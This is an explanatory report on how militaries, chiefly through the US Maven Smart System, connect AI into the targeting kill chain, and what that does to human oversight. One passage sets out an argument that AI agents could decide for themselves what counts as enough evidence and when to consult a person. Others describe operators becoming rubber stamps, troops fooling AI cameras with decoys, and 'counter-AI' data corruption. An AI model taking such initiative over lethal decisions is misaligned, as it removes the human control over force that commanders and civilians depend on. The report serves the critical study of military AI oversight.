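# The integration of AI into military operations and what it means for human oversight

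## What military integration of AI means, and who oversees it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to read images, translate intercepted messages, plan supplies, guide weapons and recommend targets. Military integration of AI means connecting such tools to shared data, to one another and to the chain of command, so that the output of one step feeds the next. Human oversight is people's ability to understand, question, change or stop what the resulting system does, before, during and after its use. Integration and oversight conflict to some degree, because militaries connect their tools largely to save time, and human checks slow the process.

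In a hypothetical strike, a drone films a truck leaving a warehouse behind a front line. Software detects the truck, other software identifies it as an army supply vehicle, and the system proposes it as a target. An officer approves the strike, and a missile destroys the truck, which was actually carrying bottled water to a village. Whether anyone could have found that out in time depends on how the drone, the software, and the officer's review work together.

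### One tool, a connected system, an autonomous weapon

A single AI tool, such as an image-recognition model, can find a truck in drone video, draw a box round it and label it. An analyst then decides whether it deserves attention and writes a report for somebody else to read. If the label is wrong, the analyst has a chance to catch the error before passing it on. The US programme Project Maven began roughly like this. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, describe it as a video-analysis tool that its operators later used for targeting; it is now called Maven Smart System and is the US military's main AI-enabled targeting platform.

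In an integrated system, the label goes straight onto a shared map, where software matches it with a radar track and a phone signal and passes the result to whoever plans strikes. One commercial example is Lattice, a battle-management product from the US company Anduril. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, explains that Lattice combines data from drones, cameras, radar and surveillance towers into one picture and ranks it. Lattice can recommend sending a drone for a better look, and it can turn a decision into orders for the vehicles and weapons connected to it. Her account relies on the company's own description, so it is better evidence of the product's purpose than of its performance. The US Navy's Overmatch programme has a similar aim, which Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, summarise as connecting every sensor to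 every shooter.

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War) defines an autonomous weapon system in DoD Directive 3000.09 as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". There is no agreed international definition, and the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, notes that the US definition depends on the operator's role and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is. Old machinery can therefore qualify. Sari (2026) gives the example of the Phalanx, a gun in service since 1980 that defends ships against incoming missiles and runs from search to kill assessment with no operator input during the engagement.

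A military system can be autonomous or integrated without being both. A drone that patrols a road with orders to attack any army truck it recognises is an autonomous weapon even if it is connected to nothing. A system in which AI does all the work up to an officer's approval is an AI decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, however many tools it connects. Decision-support systems analyse information or recommend actions to a person who makes the formal decision. According to *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, typical outputs are a proposed target, an estimate of collateral damage or a suggested course of action.

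Whether a person makes the decision to engage a target can depend on a system's settings and the operator's orders. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the American Patriot missile system as an example. In manual mode, a person decides whether to engage the target, but in "auto-fire" mode the same hardware engages it alone. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), Anduril's Altius drones, a newer example, can carry out a whole mission themselves, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

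Public debate has mostly been about weapons. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that decision support has had comparatively little attention. This imbalance is a problem if, as Just Security suggests, autonomy may in future lie less in any single weapon than in a network of connected platforms.

### The kill chain, step by step

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Military doctrines divide it differently, but Blanchard and Bruun reduce several of them to four phases: setting goals, finding targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing it afterwards. Autonomous weapons operate only in the mission phase, while decision support can be used in all four. Blanchard and Bruun think that using AI to set goals is probably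 still more aspiration than fact.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account by the AI Now Institute and Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, divides the kill chain into six stages and follows a fictional man, Christo, through them. It is advocacy, and its plot shows how things go wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often they do. But it lists the type of AI used at each stage, and most of those types could be involved in targeting the truck.

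Anomaly-detection software first spots the truck by comparing new images with old ones and flagging what differs. In the Airwars story, it flags twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. A convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns to recognise objects from example images, can then label the vehicle. Anomaly-detection software may struggle to tell a threat from ordinary variation, because a newly opened warehouse also brings new trucks.

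Identifying a truck as an army truck takes data fusion, the matching of reports from different sensors to one object. Davidovic imagines a radar return showing 45 miles an hour and a camera track showing 38, which may well be the same vehicle measured from different angles and with different delays. Older systems match such reports using rules that engineers write in advance for each pair of sensors. In her account, a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind modern chatbots, could work out the match from context. Software can also link a phone in the cab to a name, translate the driver's messages, count his contacts with known soldiers and combine the results into a score. The driver in her example, Christo, scores seven out of ten, the fictional army's threshold for treating somebody as a member of the enemy force.

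Target nomination is a proposal, by a person or a machine, to consider something for attack. When a system nominates a truck, for example, it ranks the truck on a list with other candidates. It may also estimate civilian harm, suggest a munition and identify the nearest aircraft able to deliver it.

The approval step need not involve any AI. An officer reads what has arrived and says yes or no, but the earlier automation changes the pace. Christo's analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, gets through part of it, and confirms the score. The command signs off soon after.

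To carry out a strike, a connected system can send the order and the coordinates directly to a weapon. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes in which decision software cues a weapons platform automatically. This removes a pause in which somebody might have noticed a mistake. Guidance software on the munition may also keep following the target after the radio link drops. That alone does not make the weapon autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because a person chose the target.

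**Assessing.** AI can compare images from before and after the strike and help draft the damage report. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn that this can be circular, because the data systems that informed the decision also filter the evidence about its effects. If the software labelled the truck military before the strike, the report may well record one destroyed military truck, and that entry may later count as evidence against the warehouse.

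### How software shapes a decision that a person makes

The officer in the truck case has every formal power, and no weapon fires without the officer's approval. But the officer has never watched the road. The screen shows only one entry on a ranked list, with a label, a score and a recommended weapon. It leaves out the forty other vehicles that passed that morning, the other possible translation of the driver's message, and the radar tracks that the fusion software discarded.

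Militaries want decision support to give them a reduced picture because nobody can watch every feed. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from this that a design choice can distort an assessment even when nothing malfunctions and the operator is careful. According to Annett and Giordano, as software ranks, frames and narrows the options, the decision-maker can become a supervisor while keeping the same formal authority.

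An error in one decision-support system can cascade through a whole planning process when several systems build on each other, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose the software links a truck to the wrong phone, one that belongs to a soldier in the car behind. The phone's history now places the truck at a barracks, and the soldier's contacts raise the driver's score, which moves the truck up the target list. The officer sees a location, a set of contacts and a score that all agree, and reasonably takes them for separate reasons to strike, although they all come from the same mistake about the phone.

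Time pressure makes such a mistake harder to find, and so does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The ICRC warns that a person who launches an attack based only on the system's output becomes a "human rubber stamp". Blanchard and Bruun write that, at worst, a military ends up effectively using decision support as an autonomous weapon.

The ICRC accepts that careful use of AI tools can protect civilians. Some states already compute estimates of incidental casualties, and software could alert troops to civilians nearby. The fair comparison is with the human staff work that the software replaces. Commanders have always depended on what their staff chose to show them, and tired analysts misread pictures too. But an officer can ask an analyst why a truck looked military and expect some kind of answer. With machine learning, the ICRC points out,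 a user may find it difficult or impossible to learn why a given input produced a given output.

Davidovic thinks AI agents would make matters considerably worse. An agent is a model that carries out a series of steps with software tools to reach a goal. An agent told to find army trucks could decide for itself which sensors to use, what counts as enough evidence and when to consult a person. She argues that this moves initiative and interpretation, which human judgement is supposed to supply, into the machine, and that approval at the end cannot bring them back. She concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use some agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal settings. She reasons from how agents work, not from observing a fielded system, and says there is no public evidence that Lattice runs on an agent. The prospect is hardly remote, though, since the Pentagon's AI strategy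 of January 2026, which she quotes, calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

### Four levels of oversight

If final approval is a weak check by itself, it matters who else can intervene. Oversight of the truck strike could come from four levels, each with different information and a different amount of time to act.

The operator or analyst works most directly with the AI system and can replay the video, question the label, request another drone pass or reject the target nomination. This person often has the best view of the raw data, but has minutes at most to review it and can examine only what the interface shows.

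The commander decides whether to attack, and a legal adviser assesses whether the attack would be lawful. Both usually work from material that the operator and the software have already condensed. Commanders can also set conditions in advance for everyone below them, such as which targets need higher approval and whether a system like the Patriot may run in automatic mode.

Before an AI system is used, the defence organisation tests the software, reviews its legality and trains its users, and after a strike it can investigate. Its procedures may leave gaps. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the Pentagon's rules for buying software to a hypothetical AI targeting programme. The rules require the programme's manager to follow general policy on responsible AI, but they include no fixed step for verifying, before the programme moves from planning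 to execution, that the technology makes meaningful human oversight possible. This finding is about the rules as written, and a manager could still choose to check.

Legislatures, courts and the public, including journalists and campaign groups, are the overseers furthest from military operations. A legislature can refuse money, change the law or summon officials, and a court can sometimes rule on a case. These outside bodies rarely know about a strike before it happens, and secrecy may keep them from learning much afterwards. They can still raise the general problem, as critics did at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, when they warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. Oliverio (2026) reported the warning for Military Times in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

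The levels depend on one another. An officer cannot view the discarded radar tracks if the developers never built a way to show them and the testers never asked for one. Investigators cannot reconstruct the strike if nobody required the system to keep logs. A parliament will probably never hear about the water truck unless an investigator, a soldier or a reporter discloses it.

### Oversight and accountability

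Oversight can prevent harm, as when the analyst notices the water bottles and stops the strike. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear the consequences. It determines who must answer for the harm if the missile hits, but it cannot undo the strike.

A military can have clear accountability with little effective checking, or the reverse. The officer may be fully answerable for approving the strike and still have had no practical way to discover the mix-up over the phone. Or several people may have checked the truck carefully while nobody had a clear duty to answer for the result. Assaad and Dorsey insist that command responsibility persists whatever the technology, and the ICRC likewise holds that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. Annett and Giordano are less confident about how this works in practice. They argue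 that as systems gain autonomy, authority spreads across designers, commanders and operators, and it becomes less clear whose decision led to an outcome.

### The legal duties

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, gives all these people a standard to check against. Three of its duties, set out in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, govern the truck strike. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require constant care to spare civilians. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that avoid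 or at least minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. A casualty estimate or a label on a screen can inform these judgements, but in the ICRC's reading of the law a human must make them. A faster system does not lower the standard. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping the precautions.

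## How an integrated targeting system works: the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the clearest public example of a connected kill chain. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, develops it for the Pentagon, and US forces used it in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Most public information about Maven comes from Palantir or the officials who run the system. Even the fullest independent account, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), relies partly on unpublished company documents.

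### Targeting before Maven

Commanders had to verify targets and weigh civilian harm long before such software existed, and large staffs did most of the work by hand. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the usual American sequence, drawing on an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate uses satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, together with a "no strike" list of buildings such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would entail. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use it to write orders for individual units.

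Staff already used software to estimate blast effects and likely civilian harm, as Forecast International's *AI in Iran* points out, but people had to move the results from one program to the next. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video and worked across eight disconnected screens. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that collecting the data took 97 per cent of the time and left 3 per cent for analysis. He was defending his own project from memory, so the split is an impression rather than a measurement.

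The handovers were slow, but each one also gave somebody new a chance to question the target.

### From sensor data to damage report

DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes Stanley's public demonstration of Maven in March 2026. The demonstration and the CSIS account together show roughly how the truck in the earlier example would pass through the system. Both explain what Maven does much better than what records it keeps, so any account of what an investigator could recover afterwards is partly guesswork.

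Maven starts by collecting data. In 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources, according to a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents often arrive in incompatible formats, and Maven brings them into one interface. Engineers connect new sources, and users choose which ones to display. The raw feeds are the record at this stage, so anyone checking a later step would have to go back to them.

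Computer-vision models then search the images. When a model recognises the truck, a labelled yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. Palantir supplies the interface, but the recognition models come from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and other companies, as Manson explained in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. An analyst is supposed to confirm or correct the label, and users can choose between models or switch one off. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that soldiers disabled algorithms when they noticed a drop in accuracy. Switching off a model is a useful form of oversight, but it depends on somebody noticing the errors. The recognition step produces a labelled object and presumably the analyst's confirmation.

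The truck next appears on a shared map. Manson compares it to "Google Earth for war", with white dots that show each object's coordinates, elevation and whether it is friend or foe. Everyone from deployed operators to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sees the same live picture, adjusted for their role and security clearance. Users no longer have to reconcile several maps, but they also lose the disagreements between maps that might have exposed a mistake. Because the map keeps changing, investigators could reconstruct what an officer saw at a given minute only if the system saves past versions. Public descriptions of Maven do not cover whether it does.

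In his demonstration, Stanley nominated a target with three mouse clicks. "Left click, right click, left click," he said, and the object became a detection and moved into a workflow. A person made the nomination, but the software had already drawn his attention to the object. Forecast International says Maven also proposes targets before and during a conflict by cross-referencing classified databases with public material such as social media posts, though it calls its picture of Maven's internal structure somewhat speculative. Once a target is in the workflow, soldiers locate it, check that it is lawful, give it a priority and send a request up the chain of command. That request is probably the best record of who approved what.

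A language-model assistant can help throughout the targeting process. Palantir's tools let users ask questions about uploaded documents and build assistants that draw on their organisation's own information. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of Maven, told Manson that a language model can process thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts develop courses of action. Defense One describes a smaller role for Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, reporting that it helped other components work together and did not directly recommend targets. The difference matters for oversight because an assistant that drafts options has more influence on the decision than one that retrieves files. The user still has to judge the assistant's answers. Saved conversations would show what users asked and the answers they received, but it is unclear from public accounts whether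 the military keeps them.

It is unclear which model did what in Iran. CSIS, writing after the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, names Claude as the model behind Maven's language functions up to then. But C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that Stanley, in a June 2026 court filing, credited Elon Musk's Grok with helping US forces deliver 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in four days. The government filed his statement to help defeat a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies Grok's data centres, so it had reason to stress Grok's importance.

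Maven also proposes ways to strike the truck, taking over part of the weaponeer's job. A recommendation algorithm lists and ranks the aircraft and other weapons nearby, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, which are all measures of military efficiency. CSIS says the same interface brings in information about where civilians are, but does not list expected civilian harm among the factors compared in the demonstrations. Neither account of the demonstrations mentions a lawyer, but this is weak evidence that lawyers are not involved, since they may well review the request on its way up the chain of command. A user then selects one option, and that choice is the record this step leaves.

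The order can go out from the same screen. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarises a Bloomberg report on a 2020 exercise at an army base in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers decided that the program was right, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. It is less clear how often Maven carries real orders. A former senior defence official, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), distinguished sharply between a platform for sharing information and one that commands forces. The official thought that Maven could in theory go from sharing information to commanding forces, and called that "a big deal".

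After the strike, users watch the result through the same sensors, and analysts assess the damage. Maven can store their assessments. This is the only step for which a public source describes a lasting archive.

### From Project Maven to a permanent programme

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Cukor had already helped bring Palantir's data platform to US forces in Afghanistan in 2011, according to the national-security site Lawfare. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018, after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Palantir started as a subcontractor and became the main supplier of the interface and workflow software.

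The first recognition models performed poorly. Manson writes that Microsoft at one point gave up on fine distinctions and had its model sort objects into only two classes, people and vehicles. Experienced drone analysts could tell someone carrying a weapon on their shoulder from someone carrying a grocery basket, but the model labelled both "person", so it was little help with the legal duty to distinguish combatants from civilians. She adds that the models improved a good deal, notably after 2022, when the United States used them to find Russian equipment for Ukraine. It passed on what they found as "points of interest", so that it was not formally naming targets. In one case Ukrainian forces hit a suspected missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans reported it.

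Meanwhile the army's 18th Airborne Corps had turned Maven from an intelligence tool into a system for directing fire. It did this in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, where developers worked beside soldiers and revised the software in 90-day cycles. Probasco counts at least 21 participating companies.

Sources give either 2023 or 2026 as the year Maven became a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the defence budget. The two dates seem to refer to different things. In 2022 the Pentagon divided Project Maven between its digital and AI office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery. Palantir says that the agency's part became a programme of record in 2023. In an August 2024 study, Probasco also wrote that part of the original project had become a programme of record, but that the Scarlet Dragon version of the Maven Smart System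 had not and still lacked guaranteed long-term funding.

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September and to move its oversight to the digital and AI office, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America. Feinberg promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability. Palantir's initial contract for the system, in May 2024, was worth $480 million over five years, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform.

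Permanent status may improve oversight. Probasco told DefenseScoop that the armed services had not organised formal training and maintenance because Maven was not yet a programme of record. Training lagged behind deployment in early 2026. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, from the U.S. Army, describes instructors developing a standard eight-hour course for operators because units were receiving the software so quickly.

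NATO has also adopted a version of Maven, which its communications and information agency acquired in March 2025. Members of the alliance had taken part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023.

### How many people use it

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gives the most recent figure for Maven's users in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Earlier counts came from several people, who may not have been counting the same thing.

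| Date | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 users | Earlier reports, cited by CSIS |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 people | Mazol, looking back in September, in Harper |
| March 2026 | More than 25,000 accounts | Manson, on Democracy Now! |
| May 2026 | More than 50,000 users | Stanley's testimony |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 people | Mazol, in Harper |

Manson's count of Maven users for March is half of Mazol's for January. Stanley's testimony is also hard to reconcile with Mazol's count, because it reports a fourfold rise in users but a total only slightly above what Mazol says Maven had before the war. The number of users has grown, but the rate of growth depends on whose count one uses.

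Many of these users probably never work on targeting. The Marine Corps now files its routine situation reports through a Maven application, and Stanley says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves. Before that, about 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Coast Guard also wants it (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

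According to Stanley's court filing, language models process nearly two billion tokens (small pieces of text) a day on the top-secret network alone. Air Force Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) quotes his estimate that this equals as many as six million pages. Nobody could read that much, so people must be relying on summaries or checking only a selection.

### A thousand targets in a day

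The best-known figure about Maven is that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) shows that the figure comes from fact sheets and other statements by US military units. It counts everything that bombers, fighters and other weapons hit, so it does not measure Maven's contribution. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven but gives no baseline.

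Most of that first day's targets were probably on a list well before the war. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the opening attack the culmination of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Caine's account is hard to reconcile with a boast by Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar. He said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

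Later totals also suggest that the first day was exceptional. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, citing Central Command, implies a much slower second day. By 6 April the total had passed 13,000, according to Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). That is an average of about 340 a day over 38 days, still a large number for human staff to verify. These totals do not show whether the right targets were struck. The girls' school in Minab that a US missile hit was also on the target list.

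Claims about speed are even harder to interpret. Stanley says on one page of his testimony that Maven and a related data platform cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and on the next that the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East fell "from weeks to hours". Both could be true if they refer to different steps, but he doesn't say which.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Officials and journalists often repeat that about 20 people can now do targeting work that once took 2,000. The claim comes from a short passage in Probasco's 2024 study. She writes that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the US campaign in Iraq that began in 2003. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, and the earlier one had more than 2,000.

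The comparison is between a wartime organisation and a cell in a training exercise. Scarlet Dragon exercises start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets, which is much easier than finding an enemy hiding among civilians. Probasco does not define "performance" or give a source for the Iraq figure. It is also unclear whether the staff count includes the company engineers who worked alongside the soldiers in Scarlet Dragon, or the people who built and updated the models elsewhere. Her team had good access, including data from the corps and a visit to an exercise in June 2023, so there is no reason to doubt that Maven saved a lot of labour. But the ratio of one to a hundred is much too exact for the evidence, and it does not show that 20 people would catch as many errors as 2,000.

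Army leaders want to go further and have units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If a cell of 20 people did that, with only one person working on each decision, they would have an average of 72 seconds per decision.

### What the public record does not show

The main gap is information about Maven's accuracy in operations. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives rare test figures: Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's success rate was lower outside deserts, which dominated its training data. These results date from 2024 or earlier, and the models have changed since. The tests also measured Maven and the analysts separately, but in real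 use an analyst checks what Maven has found, so the error rate of the two together would be more useful.

CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it offers no error data. The public does not know how many of the 13,000 targets in Iran began as AI detections, how often people rejected a nomination, or how long they spent reviewing each one. A high rejection rate could mean that reviewers were careful or that the model was poor. A rate near zero, at several hundred targets a day, would be a reason to worry that approval had become a formality.

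When DefenseScoop asked all 11 US combatant commands about the move to a permanent programme, most said little or referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security. Palantir also referred questions to the Pentagon. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew which vehicles the models miss would use those vehicles. Publishing overall rejection and error rates would reveal much less. The former defence official pointed out that the Pentagon was meanwhile publishing daily videos of the targets it had hit.

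## Why integration is expected to become a central direction

Maven already connects much of the kill chain, and the US government wants the rest of its military to work similarly. The clearest official forecast of this shift is the Pentagon's AI strategy, issued on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth predicts that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" and orders the whole department to become an "AI-first" force. Because Hegseth can order the department to adopt AI, his prediction is better evidence of what the Pentagon will buy than of how wars will be fought.

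The strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single leader who must show progress every month.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents for battle management and decision support |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster and better combat simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
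| Project Grant | Moving deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

Agent Network matters most for integration, because it is meant to cover everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth doesn't estimate either risk. The comparison surely depends on the task, because poor alignment in a scheduling assistant wastes time, while in a targeting agent it could get people killed.

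Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of the seven projects and had said nothing about their status by mid-August.

In the wider case for the forecast, which does not depend on Hegseth, sensors produce more data than people can read, so militaries automate the reading. The next step then becomes the bottleneck, so they automate that too. Rivals do the same, which makes it risky to stop, and commercial developers keep supplying better models. Eventually budgets, commands and careers depend on the connected system, which makes it hard to abandon. These premises are all at least partly true. Together they make a good case that militaries will adopt integrated AI widely, but a much weaker one that it will decide wars.

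### More data than people can read

*Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) states that events on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace now move too fast for "unaided human cognition". The paper offers no measurement of this, but Stanley's testimony about overworked drone analysts probably lends the claim some support.

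According to Mishra and colleagues, Ukrainian forces used Palantir's MetaConstellation to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence during the liberation of Kherson. This gave them accurate positions for Russian troops, which they used for long-range strikes. Ukraine's own battle-management system, Delta, puts reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared map. Both systems are useful because they combine sources that would be hard to compare by hand.

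The US military generates a lot of data, but AI often cannot use it. Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, gives examples in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment and the most detailed sceptical account of US adoption. The manager of Project Linchpin, an Army programme for supplying trusted AI, said in 2024 that the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. A Navy technology officer said that the fleet captured only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produced. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with suppliers do not secure the rights.

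Some of the data is also false because the enemy planted it. Russian and Ukrainian troops set out inflatable and plywood decoy weapons, build fake bunkers and wear cloaks that hide their body heat. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes or pretending to be trees. Integration may help expose simple decoys, since a plywood tank has no engine heat and sends no radio signals. But the enemy can add a heater and a transmitter, and then the sensors will all wrongly indicate a real tank.

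### Why the human decision becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a targeting team takes two hours to deal with one truck. The team then buys software that finds the truck, identifies it and assigns a weapon, but an officer still makes the decision the same way as before. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show the mechanism.

| Step | Before (minutes) | After (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 60 | 2 |
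| Identifying | 30 | 2 |
| Deciding | 10 | 10 |
| Assigning a weapon | 20 | 1 |
| **Total** | **120** | **15** |
| Decision as share of total | 8% | 67% |

The officer's decision still takes ten minutes, but it now accounts for two thirds of the total time. Before the change, cutting it to five minutes would have shortened the process by only about 4 per cent, and hardly anyone would have bothered. Now the same cut would shorten it by a third, while even instant software would save only five minutes. The part of a process that nobody speeds up limits how fast the whole can get, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. With a ten-minute decision, this team can never work more than twelve times as fast as it did originally.

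The number of targets adds to the pressure. Suppose all four steps run at the same time, on different trucks. Before the change, the finding team delivered one truck an hour. The officer needed ten minutes to decide on it and could use some of the remaining fifty for a second look. The software delivers a truck every two minutes, or thirty an hour, but the officer can still decide on only six. After an eight-hour shift, 192 trucks are waiting for a decision.

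The commander could bring in four more officers to preserve the ten minutes per truck, but this requires trained people. Alternatively, the original officer could spend two minutes on each truck. The commander could also approve whole categories of target in advance, have the software hide the low-ranked trucks, or let weapons engage without individual approval. These alternatives to adding officers all reduce the human judgement each truck receives. Another option is to let the queue grow and accept that some trucks will get away.

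Some advocates of integration already favour changing the human's role. Annett recommends "dynamic placement of the human relative to the machine" instead of fixed control points. People would approve individual actions where escalation or the law is the main concern, and supervise from a distance where speed matters more. They could also shape the system's goals and thresholds beforehand. Annett wants to preserve human authority, but her proposal shows how an argument for faster data processing can become an argument for fewer approvals.

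Despite this arithmetic, militaries do not have to shorten the decision. A shortage of aircraft, munitions or genuine targets may limit the number of strikes instead. US officials credit Maven with processing up to 5,000 targets a day, about fifteen times the average number that US forces struck daily in Iran. If the two figures are comparable, something other than targeting speed limited the campaign for most of its length, and officers could have checked targets more carefully without delaying many strikes. Speed also matters much less for fixed targets such as warehouses than for mobile missile launchers, which can escape in five minutes.

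### Rivals and the pressure to keep up

In July 2017, three months after the Pentagon created Project Maven, China published a national plan for AI that covered the economy, society and security. In 2020 its leaders affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technology, as part of Xi Jinping's goal of modernising the Chinese military by 2035. "Intelligentized" warfare is the related doctrine that AI will be part of operations in every domain and define future conflict. China also ties its civilian technology industry closely to its armed forces, and its laws compel companies to cooperate with state security agencies on request. Mishra and colleagues mention researchers at Xi'an Technological University who used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. This shows that Chinese researchers are interested in military uses of AI, but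 it is weak evidence of what Chinese units can do.

American officials cite such efforts as a reason to hurry. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that rivals' plans for intelligentized warfare pressure US forces to adopt AI faster to stay relevant and deter attack. It also warns that the same competition can make institutions less willing to evaluate what they adopt.

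China has problems too. It has not fought a major war since 1979, while Hegseth's strategy lists two decades of American combat data as an advantage no other military can copy. According to Steckler, China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data, exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms and striking its data centres. The officers who teach these methods presumably suspect that their own systems can fail in the same ways.

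A forecast of adoption depends less on whether China is actually ahead in military AI than on whether Washington believes it might be, and the same is true of Beijing's beliefs about the United States. Each government can cite the other's plans to justify its own, so the belief is partly self-fulfilling. However, it is not evidence that either side is buying systems that work.

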